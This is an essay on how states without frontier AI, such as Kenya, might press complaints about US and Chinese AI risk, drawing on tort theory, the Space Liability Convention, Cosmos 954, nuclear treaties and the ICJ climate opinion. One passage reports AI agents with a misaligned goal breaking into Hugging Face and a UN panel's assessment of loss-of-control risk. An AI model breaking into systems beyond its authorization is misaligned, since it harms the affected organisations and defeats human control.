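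Häggström starts his essay with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and his family. Any sane passenger would decline. But Häggström wouldn't object if the chance were one in 10³⁰, and he says the same of an AI model with that chance of ending civilization. So some risk of extinction is tolerable, and the dispute is about how much.

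The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström gives no figure of his own, but he judges the actual risk to be well into double digits and far above what he would accept. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 deaths in expectation, though he hesitates to rely on that calculation alone when the probability is so small.

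He also warns against applying a figure like 2% to each new model, because after 35 models with a 2% risk each, human extinction would be more likely than not.

Aaronson would accept a risk as high as 2% because other things also threaten humanity, and AI might save it from them. Suppose there were a 5% chance of extinction this century without advanced AI, and that AI would cut this to 2% while adding a 2% risk of its own. The total would fall to about 4%, and people in Kenya would be safer along with everyone else. This is probably the best kind of benefit to set against a risk of extinction, because it protects people from the same harm. But it is hard to show that AI would reduce the other threats when many governments fear that it will help people make biological weapons.

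The strongest argument for speed is that slower progress also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that better medicine might cure. A healthy 25-year-old can wait ten years for safer AI, but a woman with advanced cancer can't. For her, accepting the risk of faster progress is more like agreeing to dangerous surgery because the disease will otherwise kill her than like the taxi passenger risking his life to save five minutes.

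The strength of this argument depends on how much a delay would improve safety. If advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points. These figures leave out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and counting them would strengthen the case for delay.

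On these figures, a short delay is easy to defend if developers use the time well, but a long one is harder because the deaths add up each year while later years of research may do less to lower the risk. If a rival built the same system anyway, a delay might not reduce the risk at all.

Hansson's test asks whether the system works to the advantage of each person exposed to the risk. The woman with cancer might have no complaint about a fast race if it was her only chance. Her healthy neighbor and his children could still have one, no matter how many lives the race was likely to save in total.

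## What a surviving complaint entitles a state to

If Kenya has a complaint about American and Chinese AI, it could ask for compensation when something goes wrong, or it could ask the two powers to make their programs safer beforehand. Fletcher's view would support compensation, which he treats as a substitute for the victim's right to be as secure as everyone else. He thinks the victim can't get a court to stop the dangerous activity or demand criminal penalties for it, because society may sometimes need to distribute risk unequally.

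This works well for the activities Fletcher had in mind. If a farmer's crop duster poisons his neighbor's bees, the farmer can pay for the hives and keep spraying. The district still gets the harvest, and the beekeeper ends up about where he started.

### Why paying afterwards isn't enough

Compensation is useless after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A smaller catastrophe might leave survivors with a claim that no government could meet. Suppose an AI system killed 100 million people and the responsible state owed $1 million for each of them. The state would owe $100 trillion, more than three times what the American economy produces in a year. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) treats the inability of any single state to remedy the consequences as the defining feature of catastrophic AI harm across borders.

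The prospect of paying also does too little to make companies careful. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of that catastrophe, the expected harm is $1 trillion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $10 billion. It therefore has reason to spend up to $10 billion on removing the risk, although the expected harm to others would justify spending $1 trillion. If the danger is extinction, the prospect of a lawsuit gives the company no additional reason to be careful.

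Fletcher's reason for letting the activity continue is also weaker between states, because it assumes a society whose interests can outweigh the victim's. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin 1982), a study of a Canadian claim against the Soviet Union, discusses a 1907 case in which Georgia asked the US Supreme Court to restrain copper works in Tennessee whose fumes were damaging Georgia's forests and crops. The court left it to Georgia to decide whether pressing the claim would do its own citizens more harm than good.

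Schwartz and Berlin conclude that a state has more difficulty defending its activity as reasonable on balance than a member of a single community does. The defense may work within a community because its members agree on what counts as the public good. Sovereign states have no such agreement, and nobody can expect them to sacrifice their people or land for the general good without compensation. There might be no compensation after an AI catastrophe, so Kenya has to ask for security itself rather than compensation for losing it.

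A state with a surviving complaint can ask for precautions instead of a complete halt. Schwartz and Berlin mention a Swiss dispute from about 1900 over a shooting range in the canton of Aargau, which exposed people in neighboring Solothurn to stray bullets. The Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting until Aargau made the range safer, then allowed it to resume. It told Solothurn that demanding the removal of all danger went too far. Schwartz and Berlin consider the ruling too local to have helped Canada, partly because the cantons had a constitutional duty to provide places to shoot. Still, it is a useful example of a court ordering precautions without ending the dangerous activity.

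Compensation remains a good remedy for smaller harms. If an American company's AI agent wiped an Australian hospital's records, the United States could pay to restore them, and Australia would have less reason to demand that the company stop its work.

### The Space Liability Convention

The closest legal model for such payments comes from space. Under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a state's liability depends on where the damage happens and who suffers it:

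| Article | Damage | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| II | On the Earth's surface, or to an aircraft in flight | Absolute: the launching state pays even if nobody was careless |
| III | Away from the surface, to another launching state's space object or the people and property on board | Only if the launching state, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault |
| IV | To a third state, when two launching states' objects collide away from the surface | Both states are liable for the whole: absolutely on the ground or to aircraft, but only for fault if the damage is to a space object |

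The liability rules for satellites are close to Fletcher's contrast between the pilots and the family in the house. States with satellites in orbit endanger each other's satellites, so a state pays for a collision only if it was at fault. People on the ground can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, because they don't endanger satellites.

But participants keep more of their claims than Fletcher's theory would suggest. Under Article III of the Convention, a state can recover when the other side was at fault, which fits Keating's view that only reasonable risks offset each other. Article II also protects people in states that launch satellites themselves. The Soviet Union and the United States each launched hundreds of objects that might have fallen on the other, and one could have called those risks reciprocal, but the Convention did not reduce liability for that reason.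 If a Soviet satellite had fallen on a school in Ohio, the United States could have claimed full compensation. A similar AI treaty would treat a teacher at that school as a bystander even if her government were building advanced AI. It would not cover her claims against her own government, because the Convention excludes damage to the launching state's own nationals.

Article IV is the most useful part for states such as Kenya. Suppose an American and a Chinese AI agent, each attacking the other's systems, together shut down Kenya's electricity grid. Under a similar rule, Kenya could claim the full loss from either country without having to work out which program was more dangerous. The two countries would then divide the bill according to fault, or equally if nobody could establish how much each was at fault.

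Neither power could escape liability by blaming its rival, because the Convention exonerates a state only for gross negligence or intentional wrongdoing on the claimant's side. The Convention's definition of a "launching state" includes any state from whose territory or facility an object is launched, so a government can be liable for a private rocket. Although companies do most of the building in AI, the same logic would make the United States liable for harm caused by OpenAI.

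Some parts of space liability law would be hard to apply to AI. Engineers can often identify a piece of wreckage, but investigators may not know who was running an AI agent on rented servers. If a criminal in Brazil modified a Chinese open-weight model, it would be unclear whether China or Brazil was the equivalent of a launching state.

A bigger limitation is that the Convention covers only death, injury, damage to health, and loss of or damage to property. A state can't claim for the risk that a satellite might fall on it, and the break-in at Australia's health portal might not count either. When two states can't settle a claim, either can call for a commission to judge it, but the award is only a recommendation unless both have agreed to be bound by it. After damage that creates "a large-scale danger to human life", the parties need only consider giving rapid help to a state that asks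 for it.

### Cosmos 954

On January 24, 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) includes the Canadian account. That afternoon, the Soviet ambassador said there should be no sizable hazard. Searchers found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada that the satellite was coming down, and it supplied much of the information Canada had requested on the first day only in March and May.

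The search and cleanup cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, which Schwartz and Berlin explain left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. In April 1981 it accepted C$3 million, just under half of its claim and about a fifth of its costs. The settlement did not expressly admit liability.

This was a reasonable result for Canada. It got money from a superpower during the Cold War, and the Convention did not require it to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. Canada also had satellites by then, but under Article II this did not reduce what the Soviet Union owed.

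It achieved much less as prevention. The Soviet Union began launching reactor-powered satellites again in 1980, before it had paid. Another, Cosmos 1402, failed in a similar way, and its reactor core fell into the atmosphere over the South Atlantic in 1983. The launches continued until 1988. Canada had also argued that the earlier satellite's fall violated Canadian sovereignty even apart from any damage, but Schwartz and Berlin found this argument extremely weak. A state that was merely under the path of such satellites would have had less to rely on than Canada did.

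### What states without nuclear weapons won

Most states were bystanders to the nuclear arms race too, and many of them asked for prevention. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept international inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Every party, including the five recognized nuclear powers, also promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty set no date for either.

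Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, although agreements between Washington and Moscow probably contributed more to this than pressure from other states. All five recognized nuclear powers still have their weapons, and China is building more.

In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021 and also requires its members to help victims of nuclear use and testing in their territory. Its supporters gained a clear statement that the weapons are unacceptable. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty binds none of them and gives its supporters no power to remove any weapons.

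The Marshall Islands has sought both compensation and prevention. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, and in the 1980s it set up a $150 million fund to settle all claims. A tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which the fund could not pay.

In 2014, the Marshall Islands brought cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six states did not accept the court's jurisdiction. The court dismissed those three cases in 2016. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the country had not made its specific complaint clear to each government. In the British case, the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

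In that case, the Marshall Islands had relied on general statements at international conferences, and a speech in New York about the dangers of AI might fail for the same reason. A state that wanted to keep the option of suing would do better to write to the United States and China separately, describe what each was doing wrong, and ask each to respond. Even then, neither country accepts the court's jurisdiction in general, so a case would need another basis, such as a treaty that sends disputes there.

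Two other Pacific states, Australia and New Zealand, had more success. In 1973 they asked the court to declare French nuclear testing in the South Pacific unlawful. New Zealand claimed a right to be free from radioactive fallout and from the anxiety it caused, as Schwartz and Berlin recount. France kept testing in the atmosphere while the case was pending, but in 1974 it promised to stop. The court then decided that it had nothing left to rule on, so the two states got an end to atmospheric tests but no judgment that the tests had been illegal. France went on testing underground until 1996.

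States without nuclear weapons had more to bargain with in 1968 than most non-developer states have now. Many of them could have built a bomb, so their promise not to was worth something. No one needs to offer Barbados anything in return for a promise not to build a frontier model. The Netherlands and Taiwan have more bargaining power because the AI industry needs their factories, but they depend on American protection.

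Limits on AI would also be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but companies train useful and dangerous AI systems on the same chips. However, a developer state could make its AI much less likely to escape control without giving it up, whereas nuclear powers believe they would lose their protection if they gave up their arsenals. Bystanders can therefore ask for a lot without asking for disarmament.

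### What the climate opinion offers

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that emits very little. The judges held unanimously that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty includes regulating companies, so a government could break the law by licensing or subsidizing fossil fuels without taking enough care.

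The court also said that when many states contribute to the same harm, an injured state can bring a claim against one of them without suing the rest, and that each is responsible for its own part. A state in breach may have to stop its wrongful conduct and pay for the damage. But to recover for damage, the injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and the harm. That link is harder to show for a cyclone than for fumes from a nearby factory, though the court did not think it impossible.

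Vanuatu won an authoritative account of the law, but the opinion isn't binding. It doesn't find that any particular state broke the law, order emissions cuts or award money.

The court's reasoning would help Kenya in some ways. The duty to take care applies before harm happens. A developer state that licensed a reckless AI project could not defend itself by saying that a company ran it, or that another country was running one too. But the court was interpreting environmental duties and treaties such as the Paris Agreement. Whether a court would apply a similar duty to AI is untested, and no treaty obliges both the United States and China to limit frontier models.

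Kenya would also have trouble with the evidence. Scientists can measure a country's emissions in tons and connect them to rising temperatures, but nobody can measure how much catastrophic risk an AI program creates. Vanuatu can point to damage that has already happened, while Kenya could point mainly to warnings and smaller incidents.

In other respects, a complaint about AI is easier to make than one about climate change. Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, so a large emitter can ask what the complaining state has done about its own emissions. Very few states build frontier AI, so most complaining states wouldn't face that reply. It might also be possible to trace a disaster caused by an AI system to a single company, which can't be done with a cyclone.

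### What a state can ask for before any harm

Reducing the risk would meet the main part of the complaint, since the state objects to the danger itself. Unlike the two powers, Kenya can ask for this without offering the same in return.

Like Solothurn, a state with a surviving complaint can't reasonably demand that all danger disappear. It can more reasonably demand that developer states count foreign lives when deciding which precautions to take. Suppose a precaution costs $500 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. In expectation, it saves 34,000 American lives. If Washington counted only those lives and valued each at $13 million, roughly the figure its agencies use, it would put the benefit at about $440 billion and reject the precaution. But the precaution saves about 820,000 lives worldwide in expectation. Even if Washington gave each foreign life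 only a tenth of the weight of an American one, the benefit would be nearly $1.5 trillion.

So a government could protect its own people sensibly and still wrong everyone else by taking too few precautions. This standard wouldn't settle how much safety is enough, because the probabilities are so uncertain, but it would at least rule out an assessment that omitted 96% of the people at risk.

Inspection rights would address a different part of the complaint, which is that a non-developer state has to rely on others to tell it how much danger it is in. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites. If such rivals could accept inspections, AI laboratories probably can too, though inspectors would need rules against leaking trade secrets or model weights.

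Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most compulsory inspections take place in states that have no nuclear weapons. An inspection system for AI would instead have to inspect the states that build the dangerous technology. Many bystander states would also need help to use it. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), a UN scientific panel found that many countries can't independently evaluate the most advanced systems. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report, cites UN figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A shared inspectorate would therefore help a state like Malawi more than a right to send its own experts to California.

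Inspection doesn't make a system safer unless somebody acts on what the inspectors find. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit the independent evaluators that Amodei wants. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish their concerns, but can't stop anything. They propose first keeping public records of who made each important decision, then using contracts that let an outside supervisor halt a system, and then using law. A rule on reporting incidents would be easier still. Canada in 1978 and Australia in 2026 both waited months for information about something that had already entered their territory or their computers.

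Insurance or a prepaid fund would address the worry that nobody would pay for a disaster that people survived. Tran explains that private insurers do best when they can identify the victims and estimate the harm. For something like a nuclear accident, the state may have to cover losses beyond what insurers will bear. She asks why taxpayers should do the same for AI, a private technology. A fund that companies paid into before any harm occurred would avoid some of this problem, and it could pay quickly, without a long argument about which company's system was responsible.

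A compensation fund may run out of money, as the Marshall Islands fund did, but it can be useful without covering extinction. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), proposes that courts impose punitive damages for smaller harms that came close to something much worse, so that a company pays for the catastrophe it risked while it still exists. Fletcher adds a reason to give bystanders priority. He thinks the victims of a nonreciprocal risk might have a prior claim on a social insurance scheme, even when an excuse protects whoever created the risk.

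A developer state could also pay for the risk itself, whether or not anything happened. Hurd raised this idea as an objection to Fletcher, but it is the only kind of payment anyone could receive for extinction. At the rate paid for dangerous jobs, 1% of income for a 1-in-10,000 risk, people outside the United States and China would receive a total of roughly $650 billion a year. For a 1% yearly risk, the same rate gives their entire income, though the rate comes from much smaller risks. Nobody could pay that much, so at that level of danger the two powers would have to reduce the risk.

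Sharing the benefits would mainly answer the complaint about being left behind, though it could justify some danger if the benefits met the conditions of Hansson's test. Some kinds of help would also make people safer. If the United States trained Kenyan engineers to test AI systems, they could use those skills to build local products and check whether American models were safe for Kenyans to use.

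A voice in decisions would answer the complaint about domination, but it wouldn't remove the danger, since a state could lose a fair vote. A veto for every state would go too far, because a single government could block almost anything. A more practical demand is that developer states consult others before their companies train systems beyond an agreed level of capability, give reasons for going ahead, and submit to an independent body that can order a delay. Washington and Beijing would resist giving a body that power, but without it, they could use consultation only to announce decisions they had already made.

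### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that give non-developer states a small part of this: a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments. The panel has 40 independent experts and published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026. *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, describes the panel's finding that developing countries often depend on technologies they can't build, inspect or audit. The panel also judged that institutions for independent risk assessment "remain embryonic", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

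The panel's most useful work for bystanders so far is probably its September 21 brief on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief gave states without AI laboratories an independent assessment about two months after the incident became public.

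The panel informs governments, however, and its reports are not allowed to prescribe policy. It covers only nonmilitary AI, which leaves out much of the directed risk between the two powers and the danger of their conflict spreading. Its members are meant to assess evidence, not to inspect companies and demand it.

The annual meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on an international law blog, counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Every government has an equal seat. That goes some way toward meeting the complaint about voice, since many of these governments have no place in the G7 and similar groups. But the right to speak is much weaker than the right to decide. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that week that agreement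 among 193 states was "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

EJIL: Talk! found that the governments' statements offered very little on where states could deal with threats to peace and security. Access to AI was their most common theme. In submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). So the lack of progress on risk isn't entirely the fault of the United States and China, because many governments used their new seat to ask for access and capacity-building instead.

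Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting ended with a call for inclusive and collaborative governance. The call does not oblige a developer state to reduce its risk, admit an inspector or contribute to a fund. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

On November 23, 2026, Barbados and the UN hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Mediafax, the organizers wanted common principles and methods that each country could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

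Efforts to share the benefits of AI have made more progress. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported training network now has 27 centers in five regions, and that Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity. The fund would pay for skills and infrastructure, not compensate victims. TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reports that Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados also called for investment in local infrastructure, data and training.

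If the framework Guterres wants included inspectors with access to laboratories and authority to delay a dangerous project, it would address much more of the complaint than anything the UN has done so far. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade Washington and Beijing to accept it.
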